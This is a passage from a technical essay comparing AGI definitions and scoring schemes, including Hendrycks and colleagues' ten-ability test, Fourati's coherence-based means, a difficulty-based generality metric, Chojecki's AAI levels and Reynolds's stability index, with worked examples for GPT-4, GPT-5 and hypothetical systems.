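Their main example is the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. A model that can't store new memories can still answer questions about last week's work if someone puts all the documents from that week into the window. Of the ten abilities, it is using working memory to make up for missing long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience.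 They would prefer a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns.

The other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model. This reduces made-up answers, but "A Definition of AGI" argues that it hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no updatable memory of its own experiences.

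The test rules are meant to block both workarounds. Graders must run the memory-storage tests in a new session, so that nothing remains in the context window, and must switch off external tools. They must also switch off search when they test for made-up facts. The one exception is that a system may search the web to answer questions about current affairs, which are worth one point, although looking up the news is surely a workaround for not having learned it.

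Hendrycks and colleagues don't count a workaround as having the ability, because they want to know whether the system has the underlying ability that people have. If evaluators gave credit for workarounds that fail on longer tasks, they could announce AGI too early.

*A bad definition of AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for the opposite answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This uses a strength in writing to make up for weak logic, so it fits the definition of a contortion, yet GPT-5 was allowed to use it during the tests. The essay argues that expense can't separate the two cases, because training a language model is itself an expensive workaround. It also objects more broadly to switching off parts of a system. For example, an AI might have four components that are stupid on their own but together think as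 well as a person, and a test that disabled one of them would wrongly fail the AI.

People depend on aids too. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without. Todd takes a middle position. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' raw skills, but he also counts the surrounding software as part of the achievement. In his view, a model that could be an AGI with the right harness isn't one until somebody builds that harness.

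The second answer fits the wording of the definition better. The definition concerns how versatile and proficient an AI is, and an AI that reliably uses what it learned last week is proficient at remembering, whether the information is in its weights or in a file. Morris and colleagues likewise grade systems only on results. The worry about brittle workarounds is reasonable, but the memory tests already address much of it. They include a delay of 48 hours or a week of further experience, and some use material that is hard to write down, such as a voice the system must match to a name. A poor workaround would fail those tests even with tools switched on. Switching tools off is more useful for diagnosis, because developers can then see which component is missing.

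Whether stored notes are allowed affects the label much more than the score. Allowing them could add at most ten points for memory storage, but with those ten points the 90% system would count as an AGI rather than a system with amnesia.

### Are the abilities equally important?

Reynolds objects that, with equal weights, a fast system with no lasting memory scores the same as a knowledgeable but very slow one. He argues that lasting memory is part of intelligence but speed is not.

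Hendrycks and colleagues reply that any total score needs weights, and that other weights would also be reasonable. They weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight, but they point out that the same relationship may not hold for AI.

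The weights have a large effect on the total. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44% and GPT-4's from 27% to 21%. But as long as every ability has some weight, changing the weights would not change which systems qualify as AGI, because a score of 100% requires full marks on every ability. Reynolds's objection therefore applies to the score as a measure of progress, not to the definition of AGI.

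### Tests built for people

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the scheme highly for being testable. The scheme's list of abilities also predates the argument over AGI, so a developer can't pass by choosing a favorable set of tasks. But a century of use with people shows only that examiners can give these tests consistently, not that the tests measure the same thing in a machine. When a person repeats a list of nonsense words, the examiner learns something about the limits of that person's memory, whereas a language model with the list in its context window is doing something closer to copying.

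Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for some tasks. They note that an AI generates an image by direct computation, whereas a person has to imagine the picture and may need tools to express it. They still use image generation as a rough measure of the ability to turn an abstract idea into something visual.

A related objection is that adding up ten abilities doesn't measure general intelligence in the psychological sense. In psychology, the term refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many of them someone has, as Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in their scores.

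Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, one factor explained 90% of the variation, partly because later models are better at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, after reasoning models arrived. The last group contained only four models, so the fall may not be real. If it is, a model's strengths now predict its other abilities less well, and evaluators have more reason to test each ability separately. Even the earlier, stronger correlation is little help in predicting GPT-5's worst results, since none of the five benchmarks tests hearing or memory of previous sessions.

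*A bad definition of AGI* also asks whether the claim is that *some* AGIs would score 100% or that *all* of them would. If it means all, an AI with a very unhuman mind could do everything people can and still fail. Todd suspects, conversely, that a system could reach 100% and still not be an AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark.

### The well-educated adult

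Morris and colleagues vary the comparison group by task, but Hendrycks and colleagues always compare AI with a well-educated individual. They aim to measure abilities that such people often have, rather than the combined skills of all of them. The test therefore excludes specialist work, so a system could score 100% without being able to practice law or fly a plane. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that the score doesn't predict how much work AI will automate. Todd thinks skilled people are a more useful comparison because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

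People also disagree more broadly about whether an AGI threshold may exclude most of humanity. Another LessWrong post is titled *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*. A commenter replied that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans, because the achievements that make AGI important, and the dangers, depend on things that most people can't do. Each side is choosing a threshold for a different purpose. A threshold that ordinary people meet is suitable for judging whether a machine has the general kind of intelligence that people have, but judging when AI could transform science requires a higher one.

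The threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues chose is higher than their definition suggests. They explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, and that a college degree is not enough. They have not published scores for any people. Some tests, such as those for speed, require only average performance, but full marks for mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry as well as multivariable calculus. A perfect score also requires keeping a beat, recognizing well-known tunes, and following a film of up to three hours closely enough to answer questions about it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are in English and often American, so an educated adult from Lima or Jakarta could lose points because of where they grew up. A blind person would lose the same number of points as an AI system that cannot process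 images.

Human abilities are uneven too, and few people are likely to get full marks on all ten. Roughly nine people in ten would miss full marks on the induction test alone. An educated adult at the 80th percentile on both versions of Raven's matrices would get two of its four points, and so could not score 100, which is supposed to show that an AI matches an educated adult.

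## Averages that penalise weak abilities: the coherence-based measure

A system with no long-term memory storage can have an AGI Score as high as 90%. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati keeps the ten abilities but replaces the ordinary average with averages that give more weight to low scores. He does this because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory.

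### One formula from the average to the minimum

Fourati uses the generalized mean. For $n$ scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and an exponent $p$ other than zero, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The formula raises each score to the power $p$, averages the results, and raises that average to the power $1/p$. With $p = 1$, the result is the arithmetic mean. With $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, in which each score is replaced by its reciprocal, so a very low score becomes a very large number and dominates the sum. As $p$ approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. As $p$ falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

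Systems A and B from the first section show the effect. A scores 100 on four abilities and 10 on the fifth, and B scores 70 on all five.

| Exponent $p$ | Type of mean | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 82 | 70 |
| 0.5 | (no common name) | 75 | 70 |
| 0 | Geometric | 63 | 70 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 36 | 70 |
| Falling without limit | Minimum | 10 | 70 |

A has the higher average until $p$ drops to about 0.28. The arithmetic mean and the minimum therefore correspond to different values of $p$, which controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness.

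Fourati doesn't recommend the minimum as a measure of progress, because it stays the same until the weakest ability improves. He thinks the geometric mean is a good compromise, but instead of choosing a single exponent he averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1:

$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

The coherence-based measure is the area under the graph of $M_p$ against $p$, divided by the width of the range of $p$. System A scores about 61 and System B scores 70.

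Like a change of weights, the new score doesn't change which systems count as AGI if the requirement is still 100%. The choice of mean does matter for judging how far a system is from AGI or for setting a lower pass mark. A system with zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else drops from 90 to about 38, while one with eight out of ten for everything stays at 80.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 re-scored

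Fourati applied the formula to the profiles that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | $p = 0.5$ | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both look much further from AGI on the coherence-based measure than on the arithmetic mean. However, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks proportionally larger, because GPT-5's coherence score is more than three times GPT-4's, while its arithmetic mean is only about twice as high.

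Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a total of 57, not 58, because they award it four points out of ten for working memory rather than five. The geometric mean of 16 also requires five points; with four, it rounds to 15. Fourati's own appendix supports the score of four: it gives GPT-5 two points for remembering text, one for images and video, and one for combinations of the two.

The geometric mean is easy to check by hand. In the 58-point profile, the nine scores above zero are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is about 0.00907. The tenth score, for memory storage, is zero, which would make the whole product zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any score below one millionth with one millionth, so the calculation becomes

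$$\left(0.00907 \times 10^{-6}\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.157,$$

or about 16%.

Fourati also simulated a later model that scores 30% on memory storage but otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean is 61, only three points higher than GPT-5's. Its geometric mean is $(0.00907 \times 0.3)^{1/10}$, or about 55%, and its coherence score rises from 24 to about 55 as well. Adding the 30 points to hearing instead would also raise the arithmetic mean by three points, but the geometric mean by less than one. A developer seeking a better coherence score would therefore work on memory first, as Fourati intends.

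### The floor under a score of zero

Most of that jump comes from the number that stands in for zero. Fourati writes that one millionth is too small to affect the scores. That is true of scores well above zero, but GPT-5's result depends heavily on it:

| Lowest score allowed | GPT-5's geometric mean | GPT-5's coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 |
| One millionth | 16 | 24 |
| 1% | 39 | 36 |

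Each time the floor rises tenfold, the geometric mean of a profile with one zero rises by about 26%, because the tenth root of ten is 1.26. The coherence score changes less, since the floor has little effect on the means with exponents close to 1, but a floor of 1% still raises GPT-5's published score by half. The floor's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. For a later test, Fourati expresses scores from 0 to 100 and keeps the same floor of 0.000001. On that scale, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 10.

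Fourati suggests treating the floor as the lowest ability that a test can detect. That is sensible, but it would give a much higher floor than the published one millionth. A test would need something like a million questions to distinguish one millionth from zero, whereas examiners award the ten points for memory storage on the basis of a few short tasks. With the published floor, a model that went from 0% to 1% on memory storage would gain 24 points on the geometric mean, even though it would still forget almost everything. Going from 1% to 30% would add only another 16 points.

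Chojecki also uses a geometric mean for his index, but without a floor, so a zero on any axis makes the index zero. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a floor, but progress on the other axes then doesn't show in the index, as with the minimum.

Zeros within a single ability cause the same problem. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning but missed the single point for adapting to a changed rule. When Fourati combined the parts with a weighted geometric mean, its reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, and its hearing, vision and speed scores fell almost to zero. He concludes that 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, but the result depends on the floor used in place of zeros. With a floor of 1%, the reasoning score would be 48%. The result also depends on how finely the examiner divides the test. If every question counted as a separate ability, each score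 would be either 0 or 1, and a single wrong answer would sharply lower anyone's geometric mean, even a well-educated adult's.

### Seventeen benchmarks

Fourati also applied the method to four models' scores on 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, which cover mathematics, science, coding, images, video and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest coherence score, at 67%. Its plain average is 72%, so the penalty is small. No model scored zero on any benchmark, so the floor did not affect the results.

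The choice of mean changes the order of two of the other models. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (40% against 42%). The main cause is a benchmark that tests understanding of what is on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. The geometric mean gives the more useful ranking for a buyer who wants a model to operate office software.

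MathArena Apex, another of the 17 tests, shows a flaw in the method. It consists of very hard competition problems, on which most people would score zero and every model except Gemini 3 Pro scored below 2%. A low score is a sign that the problems are hard, not that the model lacks an ability people have, but it reduces the coherence score in the same way as an inability to remember the previous day. Fourati warns that a percentage means little unless the tests cover all the essential abilities, and these 17 do not test lasting memory. Gemini 3 Pro's 67% is therefore not comparable with GPT-5's 24%.

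Brett Reynolds, whose objection to adding up abilities appeared in the first section, has since split the problem into two questions in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026). The first is whether the scores share a scale, so that five points in law represent as much improvement as five points in mathematics. The second is whether it is acceptable for a gain in one to offset a failure in the other. Fourati's exponent deals only with the second question. A minimum-profile rule partly avoids the first, because it compares each score with a threshold for that ability and never adds scores, but someone still has to decide that the thresholds for law and mathematics represent the same stage.

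### The claimed match with outside tests

Fourati argues that the coherence score measures something real because it is close to two outside results. GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58 to its results on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's coherence score of 7 is close to its reported 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Each comparison covers only one model, and neither holds up well.

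The 6% in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) is the score of a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, not of the 2023 GPT-4. It is also a harmonic mean, which Kazemi and colleagues chose for the same reason as Fourati, to penalize models that do well on only a few tasks. On a smaller version of the benchmark, scored with a plain average, GPT-4o got 23.5%, which is close to GPT-4's plain average of 27 and far from its coherence score of 7. The agreement therefore seems to come mostly from comparing one penalized average with another.

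The 6% also depends on an arbitrary constant. GPT-4o scored zero on two of the 23 tasks, so Kazemi and colleagues added one percentage point to every score before taking the harmonic mean. If they had added a tenth of a point, GPT-4o's result would have been about 1%.

The other comparison mixes configurations, because Hendrycks and colleagues measured GPT-5's profile in "Auto" mode, whereas the two ARC-AGI-2 results come from the Pro version and from a high reasoning setting. The match is also unlikely to last, since GPT-5.5 scores 85% on the same puzzles. If GPT-5.5 still can't store memories between sessions, its coherence score can't be above about 38, even with full marks for everything else.

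BIG-Bench Extra Hard is better evidence that the choice of average matters in practice. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a higher plain average than every general-purpose model that Kazemi and colleagues tested, but two of those models beat it on the harmonic mean. R1 scored 76.5% on counting objects and zero on two other tasks. But a zero doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below random guessing mostly came from models that ran out of output space before giving a final answer.

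Later results on the same benchmark show the same pattern. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports accuracies of 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and 20.2% for Skywork-OR1 32B, but harmonic means of 8.7 and 5.3. The software could not extract an answer from about half of Skywork's responses, compared with 4% of Llama's. An examiner using a strict average should check for such failures before concluding that an ability is missing.

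### Generality as a separate measurement

A low score can mean a missing ability or a hard test, and Fourati's formula treats the two alike because it doesn't account for difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, base their measure on difficulty. They consider an agent fully general if it can do every task up to a certain difficulty, even a low one. They treat the level of difficulty an agent can handle separately, as its capability.

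Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that both average 0.625 across six tasks. The first gets a fairly similar score on every task, while the second fails two of them completely. The researchers count the second agent as more general, even though the first looks more balanced. Their reason is that the tasks contain questions from four subject areas at three levels of difficulty, and the second agent does consistently well on the easy questions, with scores that drop sharply as the questions get harder. The first gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones.

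Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves. Its capability $\Psi$ is the area under that curve, and its generality is the reciprocal of a quantity called spread:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}.$$

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond. Its capability is 5 and its spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$, so its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half of the problems at every level. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$, so its generality is 0.2. If the first agent solves one problem of difficulty 4, we can predict that it will solve all the others at that level, whereas a success by the second agent gives us little basis for predicting its next result.

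Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to work out the missing letters in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. Their profiles were jagged even within this single type of puzzle, because they solved some hard series that fitted their method and failed easier ones that didn't. On a different benchmark, however, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

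More capable people were not less general. The correlation between capability and a normalized version of generality was 0.03 among the 496 people who solved mazes and 0.36 among the 48 who did the letter series. High ability therefore does not have to come with specialization, at least on these tests.

The measure can't assign stages by itself. A program that does every trivial task and nothing else has infinite generality, so a stage would also need a minimum level of capability. The larger obstacle is the difficulty scale, which would have to cover tasks as different as calculus and remembering a conversation. On a scale based on what people find hard, remembering a person mentioned two days earlier is easy, so GPT-5's inability to do it greatly lowers its generality. On a scale based on AI models' results, the same task would be among the hardest, and GPT-5 would look much more general.

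### Do AI scores rise together?

These penalties change rankings less if the models that are best at one ability are usually best at the others, because the average and the minimum then put models in nearly the same order. The two orders can be very different if scores on different abilities vary independently.

Scores on common benchmarks do rise together. Zhu (2026) analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard that runs every model under the same conditions in *One Capability or Many?*. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component explained 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing and that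 evaluators need tests of more basic and distinct abilities.

Part of this pattern comes from progress over time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor. After he adjusted for release date, that factor's share of the common variation dropped from 74.5% to just under 60%. He also reports that the average correlation on an older leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size.

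Zhu tested more directly whether one number is enough by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven, first with a single general factor and then with three factors. Three factors gave better predictions both for the four benchmarks that imitate paid work and for the other eight. The improvement was real but small, about 4% of a benchmark's variance. It appeared with the linear methods, which predicted best, but three factors did worse than one with methods based on decision trees. Models seem to have some separate strengths, but on these benchmarks those strengths are minor compared with overall quality.

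Other researchers have identified a few of the separate strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale that predicts most of their scores well, but it cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second component. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Claude models often combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, although his samples were very small.

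Even if abilities were perfectly correlated, the minimum would still matter for assigning stages, because correlation doesn't show whether a model scores high enough on every ability. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on mathematics and 4, 5 and 6 on memory. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and the average and the minimum rank the models in the same order. But all three models fail a rule that requires 50 on each ability, because their memory scores are too low.

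Like Krakauer's benchmarks, Zhu's leave out the abilities that matter most for this question. They cover knowledge, coding, long documents, instructions and professional tasks. Zhu excluded the only benchmark that uses images because too few models had scores for it. If every model scores zero on an ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did on memory storage, the scores don't vary and so can't be correlated with anything. Reynolds points out more generally that a strong common factor describes only the models and tests in the sample. An evaluator could reasonably drop a few overlapping tests of coding or knowledge, but would still have to test memory, hearing and vision directly.

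## Schemes with a numerical threshold on every ability

A system with a weak ability can still pass a threshold on an average that penalizes weak abilities, if its other scores are high enough. Chojecki's Autonomous AI (AAI) scale, from November 2025, uses such an average to compare systems but assigns levels by separate minimum scores. It is the most explicit minimum-profile scheme for AGI. The levels are AAI-0 (fixed automation, such as a script that fills in forms), AAI-1 (a language model that uses tools), AAI-2 ("Self-Improving AI"), AAI-3 ("Baby AGI"), AAI-4 ("Full AGI") and AAI-5 (superintelligence).

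### Ten axes from 0 to 1

Chojecki calls the abilities "axes". The table gives the minimum score on each axis for AAI-2 to AAI-4, along with the scores of a hypothetical System E, which is strong at everything except memory.

| Axis | What evaluators measure | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 | System E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions in a row without human help, up to a cap | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
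| Generality | Share of task families in which average quality meets a target | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Planning | Depth of the plans it can carry out | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Memory | How slowly it forgets, and how many logged facts it can retrieve | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Tool use | Range of tools, and success when their interfaces change | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | Gains from changes the system makes to itself | Above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
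| Coordination | Gains from using several agents instead of one | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| World model | Accuracy of its stated probabilities | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks completed per dollar, at a set quality | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Embodiment | Reliability and safety of a robot body | Optional | Optional | Optional | Not tested |

To turn a raw result $r$ into a score $x$, evaluators choose a lower anchor $L$ and an upper anchor $U$:

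$$x = \frac{r - L}{U - L},$$

and they cut the score off at 0 and 1. Chojecki suggests a well-tuned agent built on a single language model for the lower anchor and an expert team for the upper one. A score of zero then means only that the system is no better than that agent. But when he compares his scale with CHC theory, he sets the upper anchor at a typical well-educated adult instead. Suppose the baseline agent completes 40% of a set of tasks, the typical adult 70% and the expert team 90%. A system that completes 70% scores 1.0 against the adult and 0.6 against the team. If the tasks measured planning, it would reach the AAI-4 minimum on the first calculation and miss the AAI-3 minimum on the second.

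Strengths can still make up for weaknesses within an axis. The memory score is the average of a retention score and a retrieval score. If the anchors are 0 and 1, System E could get its 0.45 by retrieving 80% of the facts in its logs while scoring only 0.10 for retention. If evaluators wanted performance on old material to take at least a week to halve, that retention score would mean E's performance halves in three days. A system with perfect retrieval and no retention would average 0.50, enough for AAI-2.

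Chojecki's written definition of AAI-4 requires human professional level in *all* task families, but his table requires only 0.90 for generality. With 20 families and anchors of 0 and 1, a system could fail two families and still qualify. His numerical thresholds therefore don't remove the ambiguity between "most" and "all" found in the DeepMind grid.

Evaluators score the coordination axis by comparing one agent working alone with a team of agents on the same budget and measuring the share of the single agent's errors that the team eliminates. An agent that does every task perfectly on its own leaves no errors to eliminate, so it scores zero on this axis and can't be an AAI-4.

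### Self-improvement and the closure tests

The axis scores are not enough for AAI-2 or above. The system must also get better over time, mostly through its own efforts. Chojecki measures this with a self-improvement coefficient, $\kappa$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{gain in the AAI-Index}}{\text{resources the agent has spent}}.$$

The AAI-Index is a weighted geometric mean of the axis scores, with self-revision given 1.5 times the weight of most other axes. For AAI-2, $\kappa$ must stay above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. For AAI-3, it must reach a set value, $\kappa^*$, in several domains, and for AAI-4 it must stay there. Evaluators choose $\kappa^*$ before the audit, and Chojecki doesn't suggest a value.

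A requirement of continual improvement is awkward for a system that is already very good, because the index can't exceed 1. Suppose $\kappa^*$ is 0.01 per $1,000 and a system's index is 0.95. After spending $5,000 improving at that rate, the system would reach 1 and then lose its AAI-4 label without getting any worse. Chojecki recognizes that gains shrink near the ceiling and offers a version of $\kappa$ on a stretched scale that gives more credit for them, but he keeps the original version for assigning levels.

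Self-revision is also one of the ten axes. In Chojecki's example, an agent installs a new search index and its retrieval accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.84. A frozen copy's accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so evaluators credit the change with a gain of 0.04. They multiply this by 0.9, because people gave a little help, and divide it by a target gain of 0.10. The result is 0.36, so this one change would take the agent almost to the AAI-3 minimum of 0.40.

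*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025), a companion paper by Chojecki, explains why agents rarely sustain self-improvement. When a model checks its own work, its checks contain the same errors as its answers, and the noise tends to outweigh the useful signal. The expected gain becomes positive if each update is small and the checker is reliable enough. Code can be checked with test suites and mathematics with proof checkers, but negotiation has nothing comparable, so the AAI-3 requirement to improve in *several* domains is probably much harder to meet than that of AAI-2.

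Two further tests, which Chojecki calls closures, examine whether the system can keep its abilities and add new ones. In the maintenance test, evaluators change websites, software libraries and other parts of its environment while nobody repairs the system. For AAI-2, it must keep at least 80% of its original AAI-Index for seven days. In the expansion test, it must find and install a new kind of tool and do significantly better on tasks that need it. Evaluators then disable the tool to check that the gain disappears. AAI-3 requires the expansion test, and an AAI-4 system must keep passing both.

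The maintenance test is less strict than it looks because it uses the index, not the separate scores. If a system's memory score fell from 0.85 to about 0.10 and nothing else changed, its index would still be at 80% of its original value. The system could therefore pass after losing nearly all its memory, unless evaluators also repeated the memory test.

### A strong system with no level

To assign a level, evaluators start at AAI-4 and work down until they reach a level whose thresholds, closure tests and $\kappa$ requirement the system meets. The index doesn't set the level directly.

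System E's index is 0.79, the same as that of a system with exactly the minimum AAI-4 score on every axis. E meets every AAI-4 threshold except the one for memory. Its memory score of 0.45 is also below the minimums for AAI-3 (0.70) and AAI-2 (0.50), so it fails those levels too, even if it passes every closure test.

System E doesn't qualify for AAI-1 either. It meets that level's minimums of 0.5 for autonomy, 0.3 for planning and three tools used. But AAI-1 also requires a self-revision score of exactly zero and no closures, and E scores 0.70 for self-revision. AAI-0 has the same two conditions and requires almost no planning, so the procedure, read literally, gives System E no level.

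This happens because AAI-0 and AAI-1 set maximums as well as minimums. A minimum-profile rule classifies every system if its lowest stage has no conditions and each later stage only raises the thresholds, but a maximum can exclude a system for scoring too high. Less capable systems can also go unclassified. For example, a program with no self-revision and a planning score of 0.15 is above the AAI-0 maximum for planning but below the AAI-1 minimum.

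The obvious fix is to treat "zero self-revision" as a description of typical AAI-1 systems, not a requirement. E would then be AAI-1, the level Chojecki gives to AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals using tools. This result is consistent, but harsh for a system that exceeds the AAI-4 minimum on eight of nine axes.

The result also depends on reading the table and the written definitions together. Of Chojecki's written definitions of AAI-2, AAI-3 and AAI-4, only the one for AAI-3 mentions memory, and it gives no score. An evaluator who used the AAI-4 definition alone could call System E a full AGI.

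Chojecki also suggests an adjusted index that penalizes uneven profiles more heavily. It multiplies the AAI-Index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median score. This lowers System E from 0.79 to 0.58, and a system with exactly the AAI-4 minimums from 0.79 to 0.67. The adjusted index therefore ranks E below the other system without excluding E from the scale.

### The worst result in each family

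The November scale lets a good result on one test of memory cover for a bad result on another. A month later Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, closed that gap by scoring each family of abilities by its worst result. If $F(B)$ is the system's score on a set of tests $B$, its score for a family $f$ is

$$F_f = \inf_{B \in f} F(B),$$

where "inf" means, in effect, the lowest value. The system reaches a level if $F_f$ meets the threshold for that level in every family, and continues to do so when evaluators make controlled changes to the tests and the environment.

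Suppose a system scores 0.92, 0.88 and 0.41 on three sets of reasoning tests. Its average is 0.74, so it would pass a threshold of 0.70 applied to the average but fail the same threshold applied to its lowest score. Strengths can still offset weaknesses within a set, because each set's score is an average over its tasks.

The levels in this version have no maximums, so a high score can't rule a system out of one. Their definitions have also changed. AAI-2 now covers broadly capable assistants with "short-horizon memory", which fits System E quite well, and no longer requires self-improvement. AAI-4 is still called "AGI", but it is now defined as sustained self-improvement across many sets of tests, which Chojecki likens to superintelligent performance. A capable assistant that can't modify itself is therefore an AAI-1 on the November scale and could be an AAI-2 on the December one.

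Noise also lowers the worst result. If a system's true score is 0.80 on each of 20 sets of tests, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, its lowest result is typically about 0.74. Reynolds recommends using half the trials to find the weakest area and the other half to measure it, so that bad luck in the first half doesn't lower the measured score.

Evaluators also can't run every possible test, but Chojecki (2025) argues in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* that they don't need to. Suppose that moving from one set of tests to another changes a system's score by at most $L$ times the distance between the sets, and that every possible set lies within a distance $\delta$ of one that the evaluators used. If the system meets the threshold on every set they used, its score on any other set is at most $2L\delta$ below the threshold. With $L = 2$, $\delta = 0.02$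 and a threshold of 0.80, that score would be at least 0.72.

The theorem is useful only to the extent that similar tests give similar scores. Jagged systems are most likely to violate this assumption, as the leading models of 2025 did when they solved visual puzzles much better from a verbal description than from a picture. Chojecki's measure of distance compares patterns of scores, thresholds and resource use, not subject matter, so evaluators would have to show that tests close together by this measure give similar results before relying on the theorem.

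Average scores can also change less than the individual results behind them. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change was under one percentage point in the average score but nearly seven points on individual questions. The average changed less because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A guarantee about average scores is therefore little help in predicting which tasks a system will fail.

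### Abilities that have to last

Chojecki's maintenance test runs for days because a single test session can't show whether an ability will last. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds makes the same point about the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score. He compares general intelligence to a biological species, whose members share a set of traits because mechanisms such as reproduction keep the traits together. On this view, an evaluator should find out how much each ability supports the others, and whether they all last through delays and disturbances.

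His weights are based 60–90% on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and the rest on his own judgment of which abilities the others depend on. In his example, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory 12%, reading and writing together 12%, vision and hearing 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%.

Reynolds objects that equal weighting gives too much credit to a system with no lasting memory, but his example weights give it more. They reduce the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, and GPT-5, which scored zero for it, would rise from 57 to 64. Human correlations are probably the wrong evidence for setting these weights. They describe differences among people who can all form lasting memories, so they can't show how much a mind would lose without that ability. Reynolds proposes a better method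 for later, which is to weaken one component of an AI system and measure how far its other abilities fall.

His stability index deals with memory more effectively. It is the geometric mean of three scores, each between 0 and 1, for how well the system maintains its profile, retains new material and corrects mistakes.

For the first score, evaluators repeat all ten ability tests after a delay, with some tools removed, or with the questions reworded. They then calculate the correlation $r$ between the old and new profiles and convert it into a score of $(1 + r)/2$. A system whose scores all fell by half would still have a perfect correlation, so Reynolds asks evaluators to report the change in the average as well.

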